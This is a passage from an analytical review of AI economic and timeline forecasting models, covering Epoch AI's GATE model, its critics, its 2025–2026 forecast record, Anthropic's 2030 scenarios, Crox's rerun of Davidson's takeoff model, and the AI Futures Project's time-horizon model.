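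One add-on deals with research spillovers. A company that pays for an advance gets only part of the benefit, because competitors and customers gain too, so companies invest less than would be best for everyone. GATE represents this by dividing research spending by a "wedge", set at 8 by default, when the planner works out what the research will achieve. With λ at 0.14, dividing spending by 8 reduces the expected progress by only a quarter. This may be one reason Potlogea and Ho found that a wedge of 10 barely changed investment in the first year.

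Epoch AI has described the wedge in two ways. In one, the planner underestimates the returns to research and commits to a plan, and the research then works better than expected. In the other, which appears in the current documentation, the wedge also lowers the actual returns, which makes the add-on more pessimistic.

Golub pointed out that companies may also invest too much, because they don't bear all the harm from risks such as losing control of weapons and because they may be racing for monopoly profits. He recommended adding taxes and subsidies to the model, partly because governments would want to know their effects.

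With the add-on for investor uncertainty, the planner no longer knows whether AI will ever be able to do every task. It considers several possible automation paths, which are identical until one of them stops rising. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will reach 100%. Once AI can do more than half, the planner rules out the lowest path. The remaining chances were 30 to 20, so they become 60% and 40%. (Epoch AI's documentation gives 55% and 45%, which doesn't follow the model's rule.)

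The planner is uncertain, but automation in the simulation always follows the highest path the planner considers. The add-on can therefore show how doubt delays investment, but a user who wants to know what happens if AI never automates more than 80% of tasks has to remove full automation from the paths the planner considers.

The last add-on keeps workers in their original jobs, which makes the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck. Real workers would retrain or move slowly, but GATE can model only instant movement or none. When Potlogea and Ho turned on all three add-ons, they used a wedge of 10 and a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks.

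### What GATE leaves out

GATE's most obvious omission is robots. In GATE, AI without a body can perfectly replace people in every task, physical as well as cognitive, so a digital worker costs only its compute, even when laying bricks. Davidson avoided part of this problem by modelling only cognitive tasks. Including the cost and production time of robots would probably slow GATE's automation considerably, because physical tasks would hold back the rest.

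Like Davidson's model, GATE has no term for data. A data shortage could matter most for tasks that AI has to learn through physical experiments, because each example takes time and money.

Very large training runs may also be hard to carry out. In 2024, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Even if software reached its ceiling, GATE's full-automation run of 10^34 effective FLOP would take about 10^30 physical FLOP, which is within that range. Less efficient software would require a larger physical run. A single measure of effective compute can't represent this limit, because it treats a thousand slow chips the same as one chip that is a thousand times faster.

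The fixed range of tasks also leaves out new kinds of work. Golub's example was people taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. If such tasks keep appearing and AI can't do them, the economy might never reach full automation, however much compute it has. He wanted Epoch AI to discuss how this would affect its main results, even if it didn't add new tasks to the model.

Leaving out other technical progress has the opposite effect. The model holds A constant, so AI can't raise productivity by discovering better materials or medicines. According to *GATE*, including such advances would make growth even faster. Epoch AI kept A fixed partly for mathematical reasons. If AI improved technology in general, output could become infinite in finite time under many parameter settings, and the planner's problem would be very difficult to solve.

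AI researchers have also complained that GATE is too conservative about AI improving itself. The model's input to research is money, so more capable AI can't directly make a given research budget achieve more. Potlogea and Ho explain that software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000%. GATE therefore can't represent a scenario in which automated researchers rapidly improve algorithms while the rest of the economy stays much the same.

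The planner also takes the place of companies and markets, so GATE has no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones. GATE is least reliable near full automation and afterwards. In the model, the planner stops paying for training once there are no tasks left to automate. Epoch AI points out that real developers might continue, since AI could learn to do valuable work that no person can do.

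## What GATE predicts, and what the economy has done since

With its default settings, GATE forecasts that world output will grow by 23% in 2027, compared with the usual rate of about 3%. According to Potlogea and Ho, the model's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI put the first year's investment at nearly $20 trillion when it launched GATE in March 2025. In the model, growth passes 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all tasks, and it becomes explosive when AI can do 50–70% of them.

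Under GATE's median settings, AI that can do every task arrives in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from a group of AI forecasters. Full automation takes a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP, which is 8.3 orders of magnitude above the largest run at the start of 2025. On Epoch AI's trend, training compute grew by five orders of magnitude per decade, and its assumed rate of software progress adds another 2.3 per decade. If both rates continued, a developer would complete the run in about 2036, so the 2034 date is less surprising than GATE's growth forecast.

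The investment is much further from any trend. Potlogea and Ho explain it by how much AI could earn. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that, so spending large sums to make it arrive sooner could pay off. This is a good account of an investor's gain, but the planner gains only if the economy ends up producing more, and moving wages from workers to the owners of AI adds nothing to total output.

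The world saves about 27% of its output each year. GATE's planner puts nearly all of those savings into AI and cuts spending on other capital to do so.

### Stronger bottlenecks and the add-ons

GATE's production function shows how growth could accelerate so early. Suppose AI can do unlimited work on the tasks it has learned, while the stock of buildings and ordinary machines stays the same. Compared with an economy where 10% of tasks are automated, output can then rise to at most these multiples:

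| Automated share | Default (ρ = −0.65) | Stronger complementarity (ρ = −5) | Default ρ, displaced workers idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 38 | 5.6 | 9.0 |

With the default settings, going from 10% to 30% raises output by about half. If that takes two years, growth averages 23% a year, even if the economy adds no ordinary capital.

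Potlogea and Ho also tried much stronger complementarity between tasks and found that this usually didn't prevent a large acceleration. The table suggests this is because stronger complementarity delays the acceleration until AI can do more of the work. With ρ at −5, the lowest value in GATE's recommended range, automating 30% of tasks raises output by only about a fifth. But going from 50% to 90% still multiplies output by 3.5, which means growth of over 30% a year if that step takes less than five years.

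Of the three add-ons, the research wedge alone has little effect on first-year investment, but adding doubt about whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks lowers it from 24% of output to about 15%. If displaced workers also stay idle, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

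By the time growth reaches 12%, AI has passed the 30% mark and the planner no longer doubts full automation. The run therefore can't show what would happen if investors stayed doubtful until AI could do nearly everything.

All of these runs assume that AI eventually learns every task. Epoch AI says that results before full automation are usually similar even if some tasks always need people, provided that AI can do a large enough share. But if AI stopped at 70% of tasks and ρ were −5, output with the same buildings and machines could never exceed 2.4 times its starting level.

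Some results may also be calculation errors. GATE has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and the search for the best plan can end with a poor one. The program therefore compares its answer with a much simpler plan in which choices stay the same throughout each stage of automation. If the simple plan does better, the search has failed. A second check repeats the search with a different formula for the value of very high consumption. When Greenblatt tested the website, one of his simulations never finished.

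### Why Epoch AI keeps the conclusions

Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, but they still conclude from the model that AI can greatly speed up growth long before it can do everything, even with strong bottlenecks. They also conclude that investing much more in AI than we do today could be worthwhile.

GATE's developers argue that it was meant to show how the parts of the economy affect one another, and that its exact numbers matter less. They had expected explosive growth at some point, because AI workers can multiply much faster than people. They were surprised by how early it came in the model and how little the add-ons delayed it.

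The GATE paper presents its results as evidence against near-certainty either way, such as giving explosive growth this century less than a 1% chance or more than a 99% chance. GATE supports this modest conclusion reasonably well. The claim about partial automation is weaker because it depends on AI being deployed as soon as it is capable, in physical jobs as well as office jobs. All of the sensitivity runs share that assumption.

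### Criticism from both directions

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Nearly every part of the world economy would have to expand at that rate, including housing, cleaning and mining by hand. Reading the GATE paper didn't change Benzell's estimate and raised Fradkin's only slightly.

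They also lowered the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40%, which narrows the range of compute over which automation happens. This delayed the jump in growth by only a year, to 2028. When they set the training requirement to 10^41 FLOP, the highest the website allows, growth still reached 10% by 2030. Benzell thought the model should at least allow for a future in which growth doesn't take off.

Their most useful criticism is that ρ has the same value for every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus have the same elasticity of substitution as washing someone's hair and then cutting it. Benzell suggested using a much lower ρ than the default, because the few tasks that depend closely on one another hold back output.

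Fradkin pointed out that automating a task may add very little. AI now writes the podcast's transcripts, but without it there would probably be no transcripts. Benzell objected to how GATE determines saving. As income moves from workers to the owners of AI, different people decide how much to save, and a single planner can't represent that. He would rather let users set the saving rate. He also suggested dividing the model's training compute by five, since several leading companies train similar systems separately.

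Golub also objected to a fixed ρ, but his review for Epoch AI was more positive. He praised GATE for taking human bottlenecks seriously, which he thought technology leaders often failed to do. He also defended the planner as a starting point, because companies in complete, competitive markets would together make the same choices as the planner, except that they would ignore how their research affects others. He disliked the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. He argued that it accumulates algorithms and chips, and can switch the workers on or off as needed.

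Greenblatt thought GATE was too slow. Its 95th-percentile preset gave much less aggressive results than his own median forecast. He objected that the model in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, which might speed up research or the construction of chip factories. It also has no separate term for the compute used in experiments, although he thought experiments used more compute than either training or useful inference.

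Potlogea and Ho cite criticism from both sides as one reason to take the results seriously. But Greenblatt's objections are about how fast AI will improve, while Benzell and Fradkin mainly doubt that better AI would raise output so quickly. GATE could underestimate the speed of AI progress and also overestimate how quickly that progress would raise output.

### The record to December 2026

GATE's investment forecast for 2025, $25 trillion, was too high by a factor of roughly 60. GATE puts the world's spending on AI computing in 2024 at $200 billion. Epoch AI (October 2026), in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since then. If a dollar buys 27.5% more computing each year, as GATE assumes at first, spending has about doubled annually, to around $400 billion in 2025 and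 $800 billion in 2026. These estimates are rough, but no reasonable correction would bring them close to the forecast.

The growth forecast is for 2027, and it will almost certainly be wrong too. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to "U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter" (Axios, November 2026). The government had revised its estimate upward, partly because of business investment in AI. One quarter's growth is a noisy measure, and GATE's forecast is for the whole world. But the United States has many of the leading AI companies, and its growth is far below 23%.

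Data centre construction counts as output whether or not the finished building is useful, so strong growth while companies are building data centres doesn't show that AI is doing people's work. Productivity is a better guide. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years ("Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...", November 2026). In GATE, the human workforce grows by only 0.25% a year, so almost all of the model's 23% growth would have to appear as higher output per worker.

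### Possible reasons for the miss

Perfect foresight probably explains much of the error in investment. The planner can direct most of the world's savings towards AI, but a company has to persuade lenders and shareholders, who may doubt that the profits will come. Even after Potlogea and Ho added doubt to the model, its first-year investment was about 40 times the actual figure. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation or special taxes on AI profits, worry about the cost of robots, or expect the future to resemble the past, but they can't tell which of these matters most.

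They see the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, though they would weigh this against the harm AI might do. The evidence is weak, because investors can see obstacles that GATE leaves out. Epoch AI (2026) says the model still needs to be calibrated against real-world data before it can make realistic predictions.

Low investment is probably not the only reason that growth has stayed normal. Under GATE's cost formula for chips, $25 trillion would buy only three or four times as many new chips in the first year as $400 billion would, despite being about 60 times as much money. The gap in chips would widen in later years.

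Slow adoption could explain more. In GATE, AI starts work as soon as it is capable and there is enough compute to run it. Benzell and Fradkin refer to the "productivity J-curve", an idea from economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms that adopt a new technology first spend years reorganising their work around it. Statistics don't count most of that effort as output, so measured gains arrive later, perhaps after five or ten years. Productivity growth of 2.1% fits this account, but it would also fit AI not yet being very useful.

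The strongest objection to the 2027 date is that much work is physical. Benzell supposed that AI able to do all non-physical work appeared at once and could take over about a quarter of all work without new equipment. If the displaced workers stayed idle, GATE's production function would give a one-off rise in output of at most a third. Firms would have to achieve most of that rise in a single year for growth to reach 23%. Replacing the rest of the workforce would take robots, and Fradkin noted that the world hasn't finished replacing petrol cars with electric ones.

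Official statistics may miss some of AI's benefits, such as better digital services at the same price. Benzell's rough calculation is that growth would reach 20% only if digital services became about 80% better in a year and GDP included that improvement. A change that large is unlikely to go unnoticed. Mismeasurement also can't explain the gap in investment, since companies report what they spend.

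The automated share is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe it directly. The model starts it at 10%, and *GATE* describes it as a hidden variable loosely related to how much work machines do. Jones and Tonetti, who count automation differently, put the share in US private business at 81% in 2023. If GATE's share has barely risen since 2025, the model should predict normal growth, and its error was predicting automation too soon. If the share is already near 30%, the predicted link between automation and growth is wrong. The data can't yet distinguish between these two possibilities.

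Adoption and physical work seem the most likely main causes of the error in GATE's growth forecast, since either would keep growth well below 23% in 2027 even if AI had become very capable.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model that separates what AI can do from how widely people use it. It describes three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. Anton Korinek and Charles Jones had earlier given Epoch AI feedback on GATE.

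In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and wages for other work are 34% higher.

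Even this is far below GATE's default run. If world output grew by 23% in each year from 2027 to 2030, it would end up about twice as high as it would with normal growth.

Several assumptions are more cautious than GATE's. AI affects only cognitive work, displaced workers have to search for new jobs, and the supply of capital responds slowly. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, compared with 0.61 in GATE. It also applies within a task, so a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer are imperfect substitutes, unlike in GATE. Because the model leaves out robots, Korinek and colleagues don't extend it past 2030.

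AI also speeds up research in the model, but this raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Physical tasks still hold back research. The model also leaves out some ways research and automation could reinforce each other, so Korinek and colleagues consider this estimate a likely lower bound.

Korinek and colleagues choose the pace of AI progress and adoption for each scenario, then calculate the economic effects. They give no probabilities. The scenarios therefore can't replace GATE's forecast of when automation will happen. The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI. The median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario, with 4% fewer people in cognitive jobs by 2030.

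Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so the figures for 2026 are compatible with any of them. Korinek and colleagues note that AI use has grown quickly while its effects on the labour market have stayed fairly small. That could mean the effects will remain modest, or that a much larger change has only just begun.

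## The older models rerun with measured compute and algorithms (2025–2026)

In 2025, John Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's measurements of training compute and algorithms. He also re-estimated how much work AI could already do. These changes moved the model's forecast for full automation of cognitive tasks from 2040 to around 2030. Astral Codex Ten later used Crox's figures to find out why Cotra had forecast such a late date.

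### How fast effective compute grew

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Crox puts the original assumption at 2.5-fold, which he took from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson (Astral Codex Ten) | Davidson's default settings (Crox) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
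| Physical compute | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 2.5 | 10.7 |

The figures of 2.8 and 2.0 come from dividing effective compute by algorithmic efficiency. In Davidson's settings, world output grows by 3% a year, the share of output spent on chips grows by 19%, and the share of chips used in the largest training run grows by 55%. Together, these multiply physical compute by 1.9 a year, and hardware hardly gets cheaper until investors recognize AI's economic potential. Astral Codex Ten counts falling chip prices separately, which probably explains most of the difference between 2.0 and 2.8.

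Cotra and Davidson were both close on spending and on the price of compute. In the measurements Crox used, spending grew about 2.5-fold a year and a dollar bought 35–60% more computation each year. Neither forecaster allowed for longer training runs, which let a developer get more compute from the same chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the training compute of the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, while Crox used a rate of four- to five-fold, which gave him roughly 12-fold growth in effective compute.

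Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which was 200% a year instead of 30%. This accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured in orders of magnitude.

### One study of image classifiers

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which found a 16-month halving time. She also cited commercial software that had halved its running time on one kind of optimisation problem every 13 months for two decades. A 2013 study of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, but she didn't examine it in detail because most of it predated deep learning. She chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's, partly because transformative AI might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

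That adjustment was the smaller part of the mistake. The study's own rate, a halving every 16 months, means efficiency grows by 68% a year, which would have closed only about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the savings. The most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

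The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10^23 FLOP OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap by about 2041. (Cotra's assumptions give 2045, because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.) Correcting only the algorithmic rate moves the 2041 date to about 2033, and growth of 10.7-fold a year moves it to 2031.

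Cotra also capped algorithmic gains at a factor of 1,000 for this anchor. At the measured rate, algorithms would reach that cap during 2026, and the remaining gains would have to come from physical compute alone. This would put the date at about 2035, so correcting the growth rate without reconsidering the cap removes only part of the error.

### Davidson's model, one change at a time

Crox's changes had these effects on the year when AI could do every cognitive task:

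| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

To match the measured growth in compute, Crox made the share of chips in the largest run grow by 150% a year instead of 55%, and sped up hardware research. For algorithms, he kept returns to research at 1.25 and made research input grow 2.4-fold a year, which gives roughly threefold progress a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). Research input growing by only 50% a year would give the same progress if returns were 2.7, but automating research would then speed up progress much more than it does in his run.

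The other change lowers the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and chose 2.5% as his central figure. He estimated that training them took about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured relative to 2022 algorithms. In Davidson's model, going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective training compute. Starting from 2.5% leaves about 5.3 orders of magnitude, and 10^27 multiplied by 10^5.3 is 2 × 10^32.

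Crox's estimate of 10^27 is rough. He knew the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and adjusted its training compute for algorithmic progress since 2022. For o1, he had to infer the size from the price OpenAI charged users.

The share of research that AI could automate makes little difference. At 1%, the requirement is 5 × 10^32, and on Davidson's default curve 10% would give roughly 8 × 10^31. Growth of 12-fold a year would make up that difference in about nine months. The size of the gap matters more, since widening it from six to eight orders of magnitude makes the requirement a hundred times larger. Crox took the estimate of six orders of magnitude from Davidson, who had little evidence for it.

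Crox also used a share of AI research tasks to set the requirement for the whole economy. Davidson's model treats AI research as easier to automate than other work, so the new requirement is probably too low for his definition of full automation.

Together, the two changes save 11.5 years, less than the 13.5-year sum of their separate savings, because shortening the distance saves less time when compute is growing faster. Even so, four years of 12-fold annual growth would raise effective compute from 10^27 FLOP to only 2 × 10^31, a tenth of the new requirement. In the late-2028 run, AI's contribution to research has to supply most of the remaining growth. Effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, compared with five in the six years from 2022.

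Measured growth alone moves Davidson's model only to late 2034. Moving it to 2030 also depends on the lower requirement, which is a judgement about what AI could do in 2024. Astral Codex Ten credits Epoch AI's numbers with the move to 2030 and says that date "matches the current vibes". Agreement with current opinion is weak support for the date, because many forecasters have seen the same trends.

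### Three scenarios and the record so far

Crox's figure of around 2030 is the average of three scenarios. He calculated them in a spreadsheet that leaves out AI's contribution to research until about a year before full automation. Before that point, the scenarios work like Cotra's method, dividing the remaining gap by the rate of progress.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
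| AI research tasks that 2024 systems could automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Gap from 1% to 100% of tasks | 4.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| Yearly growth in physical compute | Stays at about 4-fold | Slows to 2.5-fold around 2030 | Slows to 1.5-fold in the early 2030s |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 3-fold, slowing slightly | 1.5-fold |
| Full automation | End of 2026 | 2028 | 2035–2036 |

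The aggressive scenario has failed. In it, Crox expected AI to beat human researchers on nearly every existing benchmark by about the end of 2025, including FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems. The best FrontierMath score at that point was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a score of 94% by September 2026, so the scenario was less than a year early on this test. Its date for full automation was wrong by much more. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

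In the central scenario, by the end of 2026 AI can do at least 20% of AI research tasks, most of society recognizes its potential, and it causes large layoffs in some industries. Investment has grown sharply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Todd finds no large effect on employment so far. The share of research tasks AI can do is harder to check, though Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

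The conservative scenario already looks too slow. In it, each leading company spends at most a few billion dollars a year on training hardware, and AI makes little difference to AI research before the early 2030s. Anthropic spends much more, though its total isn't directly comparable because it includes the cost of serving customers. Crox later said that his central scenario had probably underestimated the cost of data centres, at about $10 billion for the ones that train the models of 2027.

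### Whether the measured rates still hold

Crox assumed that the extra training compute came from developers using a larger share of the world's chips, and he kept Davidson's slow growth in chip spending. That slow growth fits the chip market poorly, since the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. Some evidence suggests it has slowed further since 2024, though the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

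The assumption matters because Davidson's model caps each training run at a tenth of the world's compute. If total supply grows quickly, the cap rises with it, and training runs can keep growing for longer than in Crox's version.

The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. These rates support Crox's fourfold figure so far, but a company can't outgrow the industry indefinitely. If a developer had a tenth of all AI compute and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would have all of it in about five years.

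If training compute grows at Crox's rate until the end of 2026 and then only as fast as chip supply, effective compute would reach 2 × 10^32 in mid-2030 instead of late 2029, assuming no help from AI research. This delay of about eight months is much shorter than the six years it would take, at the measured growth rates, to get from Crox's lower training requirement to the higher one.

Physical FLOP may also be a poor measure of how much AI the world can run. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are better at this work than their arithmetic speed suggests. Davidson's model would miss that gain, although the gain affects how many tasks AI can carry out more than how capable the largest model is.

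Crox's threefold rate for algorithmic progress has held up fairly well. Epoch AI still used it at the end of 2025, attributing the gains to better training techniques and data. The main doubt comes from Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore result from using more compute, and would slow whenever growth in compute does.

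A forecast that starts in 2022 also can't count the switch to transformers again, because developers had already made it. The 700-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report doesn't include that switch, since GPT-2 was already a transformer. Spread over seven years, the saving comes to about 2.5-fold a year. Using that rate instead of threefold would delay a forecast with Crox's requirement by only about five months. The rate is still far above the 30% a year that Cotra and Davidson assumed. However, matching GPT-2 is now easy, so progress on the most advanced models may be faster.

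Another possible slowdown is in training models to reason, which contributed a lot to progress in 2024 and 2025. As Epoch AI noted, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing compute for this training at the same pace for only another year or two before reaching the limits of their hardware.

### How forecasts of capabilities have done

If effective compute grew much faster than forecasters had assumed, they should also have underestimated AI's capabilities. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results and found that most people had underestimated them. Superforecasters and the public did so the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

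| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

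Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026).

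Todd attributes his errors partly to his uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Epoch AI found that, in a survey about the end of 2025, the median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. The same forecasters were too low on two other tests. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, but the result was 72.6%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, they were 20 percentage points too low.

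*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027, overestimated the pace of AI progress but still did better than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

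Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They were much further off on benchmark scores, which suggests that those scores are an unreliable guide to the share of tasks automated.

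## Replacing the brain estimate with measured AI performance (2025–2026)

Crox based his training requirement on what AI could do in 2024, but he still needed Davidson's guess of how far AI was from full automation. Forecasters can also estimate that distance by plotting measured AI performance against effective compute and extending the line to the level that would count as full automation.

In 2023, Epoch AI tried replacing the brain estimate with scaling laws, which are equations for how a language model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. Some error is unavoidable, and the excess over that minimum determines how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. If the excess is 0.01 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, and a token is a word or part of one), the judge gains 0.01 nats of evidence with each token. The judge needs 4.6 nats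 to reach odds of 100 to 1, which takes about 460 tokens. Epoch AI reasoned that a model able to imitate an expert over the length of a scientific paper could do the work of writing one. The compute needed for that imitation is an upper bound on the compute needed for the work, since AI could do the work without writing exactly as a person would.

This removes the brain from the calculation, but the forecaster has to choose the length of text, and the answer is very sensitive to that choice. Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, imitating a person across a text ten times as long takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more training compute.

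### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a model that starts from test results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits the brain-based forecasts with a surprisingly good record for their time, but argues that benchmark trends are now better evidence of how much effective compute is needed. The benchmark comes from the organisation METR, which tests AI systems on software tasks of known difficulty. METR calculates each system's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate.

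The model's first milestone is the "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The simplest forecast would extend METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough. The AI Futures Project also considers that growth in compute and staff may slow, that AI may speed up AI research, and that each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last.

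At each step, effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The share follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. By default it levels off at 105%. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but a curve that levelled off at 100% would never quite reach full automation. With a ceiling of 101% and the same slope, going from 50% to 100% would take about one and a half times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as with a ceiling of 105%.

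The model then combines human programmers and AI agents into a single quantity of coding labour, using a CES function with ρ at about −2 (σ is a third). Coding uplift is the factor by which AI increases that quantity. It is at most 2.8 when half of all coding tasks are automated and at most 32 when 90% are, by the limit formula from the economists' task models.

Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a developer can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and interpreting them, determines how much the developer learns from each one. The results improve software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

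After the automated coder, the next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's research taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. AI then improves itself. If its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capabilities takes less time than the one before, even without extra compute. Otherwise, the acceleration can fade until the developer gets more chips. A later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it resembles full automation in Davidson's model. The AI Futures Project translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

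The model leaves out automated hardware research, automated chip production and the wider economy. Its compute supply follows a preset path, as Cotra's did. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, thinks these omissions make some takeoffs too slow. With his parameters, the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years, which he raised to 60%, mainly to allow for hardware and general automation. But he moved the automated coder's arrival later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, because the model might contain unknown mistakes and has no separate limit on training data.

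### Time horizons

In the original version, the forecaster decides what time horizon an automated coder would have, then calculates how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. The answer depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes less or more than the one before. Suppose the horizon has to double ten times and the first doubling takes six months. The total is five years if every doubling takes equally long, three years and three months if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and eight years if each takes 10% more. The model does the same arithmetic with effective compute instead of months.

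The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. This is reasonable in the long run, but it doesn't determine how much the trend is accelerating now. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa points out that changing the one parameter for this effect can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

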